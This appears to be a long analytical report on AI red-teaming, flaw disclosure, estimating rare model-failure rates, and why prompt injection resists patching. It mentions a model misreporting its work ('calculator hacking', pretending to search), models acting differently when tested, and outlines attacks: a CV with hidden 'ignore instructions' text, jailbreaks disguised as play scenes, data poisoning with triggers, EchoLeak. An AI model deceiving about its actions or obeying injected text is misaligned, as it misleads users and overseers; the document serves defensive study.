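Cattell and colleagues object first to the word "vulnerability". The CVE programme gives product owners some latitude, but it defines the term more narrowly than CERT/CC does, as a weakness that someone can exploit in a way that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means reading secrets, altering data or programs, or stopping the system from working. A hiring model that unfairly ranks women below men doesn't meet this definition. They therefore propose the term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope.

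Their other objection is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call for no more than extra training data. But a repeatable method for getting spam past the filter is worth reporting, and some outputs are so bad that even a single case is worth reporting. Someone has to decide how much each report matters. A tester may gather a skewed sample to make a fair model look biased, and a company may reject a sound report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check.

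Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is their answer to these problems. It begins with the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its intended uses. Cattell and colleagues want the card to cover the whole product and to state two things precisely:

- **Intent** is what the product is for, with measurable promises where possible. The maker of a malware detector might promise a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1 for customers with more than 100 machines.
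- **Scope** sets the limits of what people can report. It lists known problems that the company cannot or will not fix within a year, such as a chatbot's lack of any protection against prompt injection.

The same output can be a flaw in one product and not in another. A developer may state in a model card that its language model can produce hate speech. If a company adds a filter to that model and promises that its chatbot blocks hate speech, a hateful answer is a flaw because it breaks that promise.

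A tester who finds a possible flaw submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. Software reruns the samples to confirm the behaviour. The company then checks whether the samples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the card. It can ask for more data or reject the report. If it accepts the report, it adds the samples to its own tests and reruns them periodically, because the failure may return in a later version of the model. Accepted flaws would go into a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE.

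If the company rejects the report, the tester can appeal to an independent panel. In security, a tester whose report is rejected can publish the flaw and let others try it, as the hackers on Bugtraq did. Cattell and colleagues think publishing works less well for AI, because the company may hold the only data that could settle the argument. The panel could examine that data in private. Cattell and colleagues expect the panel to hear few cases, and suggest that outside experts who already audit AI systems could serve on it.

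General-purpose models need one more rule, since people use them for tasks that no developer listed. Under a "common use" clause, the company would set a threshold, such as a percentage of users, check every few months which new uses had passed it, and add those uses to the card. If a report about an unlisted use arrived first, the panel would decide whether the use was common and how serious the harm was, and could recommend a mitigation or public disclosure. For example, if many people relied on a chatbot for advice about medicines, its maker could not dismiss every report of a wrong dose just because the card didn't mention medicine.

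In the laboratory supplier's case, the card might include a promise that the assistant will not explain how to grow dangerous viruses. The tester would submit the request for a scene from a play, along with all twenty results. The supplier might run the request a thousand more times and argue that three alarming scenes in twenty were bad luck. If the supplier refused to show its results, the tester could ask the panel to look at them. The panel would still need a virologist to say whether the scenes contained usable instructions.

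DEF CON hosted a trial of these ideas in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes how participants tested a single model with Inspect, a free tool from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and looked for behaviour that significantly violated the model's card. One striking answer had been enough the year before, but participants now had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Human judges spent the whole weekend assessing the reports.

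CSET, one of whose researchers won the competition, called the event a step in the right direction. It also concluded that prompt-based testing and cyber red-teaming need different expertise and cannot replace each other, which is a reason not to treat either as a version of the other. The trial showed that people can write and judge such reports, but it could not test how a company that had not volunteered would respond to them.

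The proposal also depends heavily on the model card, which the company writes itself. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while the French developer Mistral's was too sparse for their process, partly because Mistral intended other companies to build on its model. Because a company answers mainly for what its card promises, the most candid developers might attract the most reports. The common-use clause partly fixes this, but only for companies that agree to take part.

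### Defects in the software around the model

Both proposals so far would give model failures a place in some catalogue. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the case for leaving most of them out of the CVE list. NVIDIA sorts proposed CVE entries for models into three groups:

1. flaws in the applications and frameworks that load or run a model, which deserve CVE identifiers in the ordinary way
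2. tampering with a model's parameters or training data, which companies should prevent by checking where their files come from
3. statistical behaviour, such as memorising pieces of the training data or giving way to a cleverly worded prompt, which application designers should mitigate.

NVIDIA compares the third group to blind SQL injection. In this attack, someone enters commands in SQL, a database query language, into a website and works out secret information from its reactions, one bit at a time. The database runs each query correctly. The fault is in the website, which passed on the attacker's text without making it safe. On this view, a jailbroken model is like the database because it computes its output as designed, and the application around it has failed to control access or catch the malicious request.

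NVIDIA suggests two tests for whether a model should get a CVE identifier. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violated a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. The PHP2Shell flaws easily pass both tests, but NVIDIA thinks models almost never pass either. Recording that one model is open to jailbreaks, for example, would not help its users much if every other model is too.

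NVIDIA allows one exception, accepting that a deliberately poisoned model may warrant a CVE identifier. An attacker can poison a model by slipping examples into its training data so that it misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears. The fault is reproducible and belongs to a particular file, so users can check whether they have that file and replace it. Even so, NVIDIA thinks checks on the origin of data and files are often a better response.

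NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument. It publishes models and sells chips to companies that train them, so a long public list of model vulnerabilities would be unwelcome. Its rule would not protect it entirely, since it also publishes frameworks. Others have reached similar conclusions. In October, a working group drafting guidance on AI products told the CVE Board, which helps run the programme, that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). However, software companies, which may share NVIDIA's interest, are well represented on the Board. OpenAI (2025) likewise says its CVE policy covers technical security vulnerabilities.

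The early cases mostly fit NVIDIA's rule. Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One concerned LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, which could let an attacker run programs through the model. The other concerned Proofpoint's email filter. Outsiders could use the filter's scores to build a copy of the model and practise attacks on it, and the remedy was to reveal less information.

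In a third case, which is harder to classify, researchers got malicious files past Cylance's malware detector by exploiting how the model classified files as safe. The problem was specific to Cylance's products, and detecting malware was the model's whole purpose. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the problem never received a CVE identifier. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 by whether they involve attacks on models, and considers it unclear whether the CVE programme is ready for them.

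The database comparison also has a weakness. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody can separate commands from text so cleanly for a language model, which is why prompt injection is hard to rule out. NVIDIA therefore makes the application's programmers responsible for something they may have no reliable way to do.

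The phrase "as designed" also makes the first question too easy to answer. If a model's function is only to turn inputs into outputs, hardly any output can count as a failure, but a developer who trained the model to refuse questions about viruses clearly intended more than that. NVIDIA's point about usefulness is stronger, because CVE identifiers exist to help people find and repair particular flaws. A chatbot that helps someone plan a poisoning may not need an identifier, but somebody still has to discover that behavior, and NVIDIA employs its own AI red team.

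### A wider remit

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, share the complaint that AI red-teamers look too narrowly at models and neglect what security has learned. But they also think security narrowed the original idea of red-teaming, which they trace to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century. They regard red-teaming as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, preferably before anyone builds anything.

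They propose red-teaming at two levels. At the micro level, testers probe the model for its limits, unusual cases and hidden risks. At the macro level, a team questions the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the laboratory supplier's team would ask whether the company needed an AI assistant at all. At the design stage, it might ask why the assistant could place orders on its own, and at retirement, it would ask what should happen to customers' stored conversations.

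This work calls for a mixed team. Engineers would examine the model, policy experts would look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists would consider whose values the system served, and specialists in the relevant field would judge its effects in practice. Managers and lawyers could take part too.

Majumdar and colleagues make six recommendations, several of which come from security or resemble its practices. Teams should study how components interact, combine red-teaming with routine testing, pass findings between the two levels, include combined effects in their threat models, and watch for changes in behaviour after release. The sixth is a disclosure centre that would send each report to everyone subscribed to its subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with one of its models.

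This remit is so broad that it is hard to turn into an occupation. A team that questions business plans, data, regulations and code overlaps with many existing jobs, so it lacks the clear boundaries that the National Research Council's committee looked for. Red-teaming of this kind might work better as a method that several professions share. Majumdar and colleagues also admit that security's practices may not transfer to AI, because models behave probabilistically and the social context around them is complex.

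### Who would do the work

Under each position, different people would handle the supplier's problem. Sinha and colleagues would send a cyber red team that included AI specialists, or an AI red team that included security specialists, and either could call in a virologist if needed. Under Cattell and colleagues' scheme, anyone could report a flaw, including a customer. The supplier would need staff who could check statistical claims, and the panel would need adjudicators, a role that only partly exists in today's disclosure system. Under NVIDIA's approach, application security staff would do most of the work, limiting what the assistant could do and filtering its inputs and outputs. Majumdar and colleagues would include the virologist on the team from the start, along with a lawyer and someone who understood the customers.

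This disagreement is partly about values, such as whether an unfair hiring model belongs in the same catalogue as a flaw that exposes passwords, and partly about four factual questions.

1. **How reliably can a tester demonstrate a failure that happens only some of the time?** Sinha and colleagues think security teams can add repeated, randomised tests to their existing methods. Cattell and colleagues think the statistics will cause enough disputes to require new procedures and a referee.
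2. **Can a developer remove the cause of a model failure?** NVIDIA wants to keep CVE identifiers for separate weaknesses that someone can fix. If developers could repair individual failures inside a model, its case for leaving models out would be weaker. Sinha and colleagues accept that many AI flaws are unpatchable, but think security's experience with such flaws is a good enough guide.
3. **How much specialist knowledge do testers need?** If a security tester can find a suspicious answer and pass it to a chemist, the chemist can remain a consultant. If only a chemist would know what to ask or notice that an answer was dangerous, security testers cannot do the diagnosis, and Majumdar and colleagues' mixed teams look more sensible.
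4. **Who can act on a report?** NVIDIA expects the companies that build applications to protect them with access controls, monitoring and filters. Cattell and colleagues rely on the vendor to make the repair, and want a panel that can overrule its refusal to recognise a flaw. If only the developer can make a real difference, outside testers will have less influence than the security testers who could sell their advice to any company with a network.

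## Whether a probabilistic failure can be tested like a bug

One working attack was enough to prove that PHP was vulnerable, because every copy of the affected versions contained the same faulty code. The tester who got three alarming scenes out of the laboratory supplier's assistant has proved much less. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the operator cuts off the least likely tokens, any text, including usable instructions for growing a virus, has some chance of appearing in answer to any question. A single success shows only that a failure is possible, and the supplier needs to know how often it happens.

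### From one failure to a rate

Suppose each attempt produces a failure with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of triggering the failure, a tester who makes ten attempts will see nothing wrong 98% of the time. But if 1,000 customers each make one attempt, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them gets the failure.

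Small samples also give only a rough estimate of the rate. Three alarming scenes in twenty is 15%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Judging a prompt by one answer is even less reliable. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt in a set, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

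Companies that accept outside reports have to decide how often a failure must recur before they will look at it. OpenAI's safety bug bounty covers prompt injection against agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, but only if the attack works at least half the time. A reviewer who tries such an attack five times has at least a 97% chance of seeing it work, so reports are quick to check. But the rule also excludes some attacks that would be useful to a criminal. An attack that works 15% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries.

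Clean results are harder to interpret than failures. If a tester sees no failures in n attempts, the highest plausible failure rate, called the 95% upper bound, is the rate p at which that result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below 0.02%, a tester needs about 15,000 clean trials. If one of those trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.03%, and the tester needs nearly 24,000 trials in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 0.02%.

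*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) states that "zero is not a rate". One of its examples is a study that found no "misgrading" by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. Another is the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, which gives one failure rate as 0.0%. Readers need the number of trials to turn such a zero into an upper bound on the failure rate.

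### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and that the tester draws them from the same mix of requests users will send. These assumptions are reasonable for customers ordering gloves, but an attacker breaks both by choosing the wording and learning from each refusal.

Rewording a question can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had one model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. One rewording raised it to 19%. A tester who asked only the original question 1,000 times would almost certainly have seen no failures, and would not have learned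 that the reworded version fails far more often.

A thousand answers may amount to fewer than a thousand independent trials. If a tester tries 50 wordings 20 times each and sees no failures, the sample of wordings is still only 50. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the wordings the tester might have picked could fail routinely. Attackers also copy one another, so if someone posts a successful prompt on a forum, the failure rate across all users can jump overnight even though the model has not changed.

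*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by NVISO, a security firm that sells testing, describes a chatbot that was supposed never to reveal its hidden instructions. Its makers had tested it against known jailbreaks, but a user found a new variation two days after launch. NVISO concludes that testers should set limits on a model's behaviour and check that the model stays within them, since they cannot list every input or acceptable answer.

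A failure rate always refers to a particular mix of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, observe that automated red-teaming deliberately shifts the mix towards prompts that make the model fail. It can find how a model fails, but its success rate doesn't measure how likely the failure is in ordinary use.

Comparisons between attacks need the same care. Some jailbreak studies count one try per prompt, and others count a success if any of many tries works. An attack with a 5% chance per try scores 5% by the first method and 92% by the second if it gets 50 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to judging a new drug's two-year survival rate against the old drug's three-year rate. They want researchers to state what counts as success, which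 harmful goals they are sampling and what the attacker can do before they compare any numbers.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate a failure rate without running hundreds of thousands of trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a group mostly from Anthropic extrapolated from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. To explain why this is useful, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million real attempts.

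Each prompt has its own probability of causing the failure, so the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few unusually dangerous prompts may account for most of it. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the score of the worst prompt in n tends to rise linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it to larger n.

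For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 10⁸ chance of success and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one time in 10.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger is remote or imminent, but too coarse for comparing two similar models. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

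The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt and that later prompts resemble the tested ones. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that when the forecasts are wrong, they are usually too high, but they can be too low if the test set misses a rare kind of prompt that often makes the model fail, such as a newly invented jailbreak.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each one to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct testing with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It could estimate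 a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Direct tests by Angell and colleagues show why such estimates are useful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, an automated grader classified at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the questions.

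Reichherzer and colleagues make use of the fact that developers often train a model specifically to stop a failure. They compare the token probabilities before and after that training, then push the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count. In their main example, a model should compare two secret codes in a way that takes the same time whatever the codes are. Sometimes it writes an ordinary comparison instead, whose running time can leak information. One batch of 1,024 runs from the altered model contained 124 failures. The token probabilities of those failures also show how fast the rate is changing, so the researchers can estimate the rate in the trained model as

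measured rate × exp(−slope × distance),

where the distance is how far they pushed the model away from its trained state.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates near one in 100,000, which would take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. It requires both the altered model and the real one, and it relies on the slope staying roughly constant between them.

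Outsiders usually don't have the parameters or the earlier version. Eshra and colleagues' method requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. It draws prompts from a fixed random process, keeps those with the most extreme answers, explores variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers found runaway answers, which go on far too long or repeat themselves. But their estimates changed substantially depending on the random process that supplied the prompts, and they present the estimates as a way to compare models rather than to forecast what customers will see.

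OpenAI has the real conversations that such a forecast needs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They then counted failures in 20 categories and compared the results with what happened after release. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

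The largest error was for GPT-5.4. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They were more useful when a rate changed by at least half, predicting the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

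Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another sampling problem that replaying real conversations reduces. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Outside testers can replay a public collection of chats instead, although Williams and colleagues found that this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

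OpenAI says that its method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming is still necessary for those. The study also concerns ordinary users. No one has yet shown that any of these methods can forecast how often determined attackers will succeed with techniques nobody has thought of.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

All these rates depend on someone recognising a failure. At two minutes each, grading 15,000 answers by hand would take 500 hours, so researchers mostly use automated graders. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers from two Meta models under attack. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model.

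One grader found Llama-2 more vulnerable than Llama-3, another found the reverse, and a human annotator found little difference. Some of the disagreement came from definitions. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, so it missed fake news that other graders counted. Other disagreements came from errors, as when the same tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. For one set of scores from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

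Researchers often don't say which definition of harm they are using. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and five developed their own. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) raises the same problem for commercial-style scanning tools, whose reported results depend on their built-in evaluators.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with 6,642 human labels and finds that, under attack, the graders often do little better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Still, grading errors are a problem for anyone who samples heavily. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false failure over 10,000 harmless answers. Some of the 74% that Angell and colleagues found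 for Llama may therefore be grading errors.

Graders can also miss failures. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and counted 494 successful attacks where the automated graders had counted 402. On answers where one grader's five verdicts were split, the annotator agreed with it no more often than chance. Because graders can err in either direction, testers can't correct their failure counts with a standard discount. They have to check a sample of results by hand, and for some subjects they need an expert to do it.

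Some failures are much easier to grade than others. A parser can check whether a program contains an unsafe comparison, and a text search can check whether a chatbot revealed a made-up credit card number. People disagree about grading because harm is hard to define, and they would still disagree if a model gave the same answer every time.

### When the model changes

A tester who has measured a rate may find it has changed a month later. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that companies can alter a hosted model's parameters, safety rules or surrounding software without changing the version or the address that customers use. The out-of-memory flaw, by contrast, was in particular numbered versions of PHP, which anyone could download to check.

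A new version number doesn't reliably mean that a model is more resistant to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance improved from one model to the next, then lost most of that gain in a minor update. An operator who still relied on the earlier results after the update would have been too confident.

Repeating the tests raises a statistical problem, because two runs of an unchanged model rarely give identical results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends a null test, in which the tester first compares two samples from the same model. If the method reports a difference between them, it will also report changes that never happened.

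### Security's intermittent bugs

Security testers have long dealt with chance. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. For example, a program might check that a user is allowed to modify a file before opening it. An attacker who swaps the file between the check and the opening can modify one they aren't allowed to. The swap may succeed only once in 5,000 tries, but the attacker can run it in a loop. By the rule of three, 15,000 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

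Testers also use randomness. In fuzzing, they feed a program enormous numbers of random or malformed inputs and watch for crashes. A week without crashes doesn't prove that the program is safe, just as 15,000 clean answers don't prove that a model is. Security teams would therefore be familiar with the kind of randomised tests that Sinha and colleagues want for AI systems. The security field doesn't always handle intermittent bugs well either. For example, a working attack on PHP's out-of-memory flaw took two years to appear.

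This reply refutes the simplest version of the claim, that security's methods can't handle intermittent failures. The remaining difference is what happens after a tester finds one. A programmer who suspects a race condition can read the code, add a pause between checking the file and opening it, and make the attack work every time. If the programmer then combines the two steps so that nothing can come between them, that attack becomes impossible. Statistics helped find the cause, but the programmer doesn't need 15,000 trials to show that the fix works.

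AI testers can sometimes make a failure repeat as well. NVISO mentions fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, or setting the temperature to zero. If the tester could do this with the supplier's assistant, the assistant would write the same alarming scene each time. But the tester still wouldn't know why the model wrote it, or how it would respond if the technicians were changed to schoolteachers. Until someone can trace such a failure to a cause, the evidence about it remains statistical, and whether retraining removes the cause is a separate question.

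How much a probabilistic failure differs from a bug therefore depends on the failure. A model that occasionally writes an unsafe comparison is fairly close to a program with an intermittent bug, because the task is narrow and a parser can check the output. A model that might help a determined attacker grow a virus is much less like one, because the attacker chooses the wording and an expert has to judge the result.

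Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Several independent teams could test the same frozen model under one protocol and a shared grading standard. If their failure rates still differed by more than chance could explain, AI red-teaming would not yet have the repeatable measurement that a penetration tester's client expects. Developers could also publish forecasts of how often attackers will succeed, then compare them with real attacks after release, as Williams and colleagues did for ordinary use. And if researchers learned to find a failure's cause in a model's parameters and prove that a change had removed it, most of the remaining difference between model failures and race conditions would disappear.

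### What changes in the daily work

For now, AI red-teaming would involve more experimental design than most security testing does. Testers still have to invent attacks, such as hiding a virology question in a play, and no statistical method will replace that. For the worst outputs, a single confirmed case may be enough to make a developer act. But for most failures, a tester who finds a prompt that works still has to measure how often it causes the failure.

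At the laboratory supplier, the tester would first write down what counts as dangerous advice, before seeing any answers. The tester would then collect many versions of the request, varying the characters and setting as well as the wording, and decide how many times to run each one. A virologist would grade a random sample of the answers without knowing the automated grader's scores. The report would give the model version, the settings, the number of trials and a range for the failure rate, with the most alarming scene as an illustration.

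Testing a mitigation takes more runs than finding the failure did. If the supplier adds a filter and failures drop from three scenes in twenty to one, the change could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the failure rate from 15% to 5%, the tester would need about 140 independent runs with the filter and another 140 without it.

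## Whether AI model failures can be patched

Counting failures before and after a repair shows whether they became rarer, but not whether the repair removed their cause. SQL injection is a useful comparison because it closely resembles prompt injection, but programmers know how to remove the cause of SQL injection completely.

### How a parameterised query works

Suppose the supplier's website has a box where customers type their name to see their orders. The website pastes the name into a command for its database. If a customer types Patel, the database receives this:

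`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Patel'`

An attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the rest of the text becomes part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every row in the table, and the attacker gets every customer's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this in three steps.

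1. The website sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do, which is to compare one column with one value.
3. The website sends the customer's text separately, and the database uses it only as the value to compare.

The database now looks up the attacker's text as a customer name and finds no match. The programmer didn't have to predict this or any other attack, because nothing a visitor types can change a command the database has already parsed.

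### Why a model has no placeholder

Programmers who know this history tend to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

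The recruiter's request and the CV reach the model as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the model's computation prevents text in the CV from acting as an instruction. A developer can put marks around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data. This helps, but the marks and the warning are just more tokens in the same stream. Training can make the model likely to treat the CV as data, whereas a database always treats a value passed through a placeholder as data.

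David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. For example, a printing service that can read every file on a shared computer might print the payroll for an intern who isn't allowed to see it. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions before each job. A language model, however, has to infer from the text whose request it is carrying out, and an attacker may have written some of that text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

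In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) goes further and says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper Schneier linked was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, since David C's argument is about current models and nobody has shown that every possible language model must mix the two.

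Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave many model failures unfixed. In the supplier's other problem, the request for a scene about two retired technicians comes from the user, who is entitled to give the assistant instructions. The assistant has to judge what the scene would reveal, and a placeholder can't help with that or with a wrong dose for an honest patient. Prompt injection may be one of the easier model failures to fix, since people can at least describe what a fix would look like.

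### The level at which a flaw lies

Some flaws are harder to patch because they lie deeper than one product's code. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels.

- At the configuration level, the software is sound but somebody has set it up carelessly.
- At the implementation level, one product's code is wrong, as in PHP2Shell.
- At the protocol level, an agreed way for devices to communicate is insecure, so every product that follows it is vulnerable. Bluetooth has had flaws like this.
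- At the algorithm level, the underlying mathematical method is weak. MD5, for example, computes a short fingerprint of a file, and researchers learned to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

The supplier configured its assistant to buy things without confirmation, and could reverse that decision in an afternoon. But the assistant's tendency to follow hidden text comes from how language models work in general, so it is closer to MD5's weakness than to PHP's.

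Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if a flaw like that received a CVE identifier. Their first example was gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting its parameters in small steps. CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers could make classifiers trained this way misclassify almost anything. Under the CVE rules, a method that nobody knows how to use securely gets one identifier for all the products that use it, so a single entry would have covered much of modern machine learning.

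The entry would have been hard to use. Severity scores assume a reasonable worst case, and a model trained with gradient descent might steer a car, so the flaw scored the maximum of 10 even in products where a mistake would hardly matter. Gradient descent also has no owner, nor a standards body that can act as one, as MD5 does. Most companies couldn't have found out which of their products contained the flaw.

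A literal reading of the rules favoured giving the flaw a CVE identifier, but several CERT/CC analysts preferred to list it as a general weakness, like a CWE entry. Many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier by a deadline, and the only known response to this flaw was to add layers of defence around the model. Spring and colleagues left open whether the flaw should get an identifier.

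Their second example was a particular trained model. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A model file has a version and usually an owner, so attaching an identifier is easier and the advice can be more specific. The operator of a security camera might switch to infrared, because a pattern that fools a heat sensor is harder to make than a printed shirt. But in 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model on the market would have had an open identifier with no date for closing it.

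Apple may already have patched a model under a CVE identifier. It said it fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but gave no further details. A prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak could leak a company's data without any action by the user. The identifier covers the flaw in Microsoft's product but not the general susceptibility of language models to prompt injection, which nobody can patch.

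### Retraining and filters

Developers who can't remove the cause of a failure try to make it happen less often. The most direct method is to train the model on attacks that worked. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models so that OpenAI could repair the flaws before wider release. By October, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

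In its July 2026 report on Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against the model in a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Attackers succeeded more often against every model from another company, but Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, where different safeguards may have applied.

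Retraining can also undo earlier gains. On Anthropic's test of models that operate a web browser, VentureBeat reported that 5.9% of attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic's July figure for its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7%. Programmers can add features to PHP while leaving an old patch in place, but each new model has to be trained to resist attacks again and tested to check that the training worked.

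Changing the written instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation is cheaper. In its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured how often the model behaved appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm: 60% of the time without such instructions and 94% with those used on Anthropic's own website. The sample was small, with margins of 14 and 7 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gain. With the instructions, the model also refused 0.45% of harmless questions on the subject, up from none. This is a configuration change in Spring and colleagues' terms, so a company that builds on the same model without the instructions doesn't get the benefit.

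Filters work on the text going into or out of a model. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" were separate models trained to spot dangerous requests and answers. In 2025, they cut the success rate of a set of advanced jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to NeuronFeed's summary of Anthropic's results, they increased computing by 23.7%, and the refusal rate for harmless questions rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

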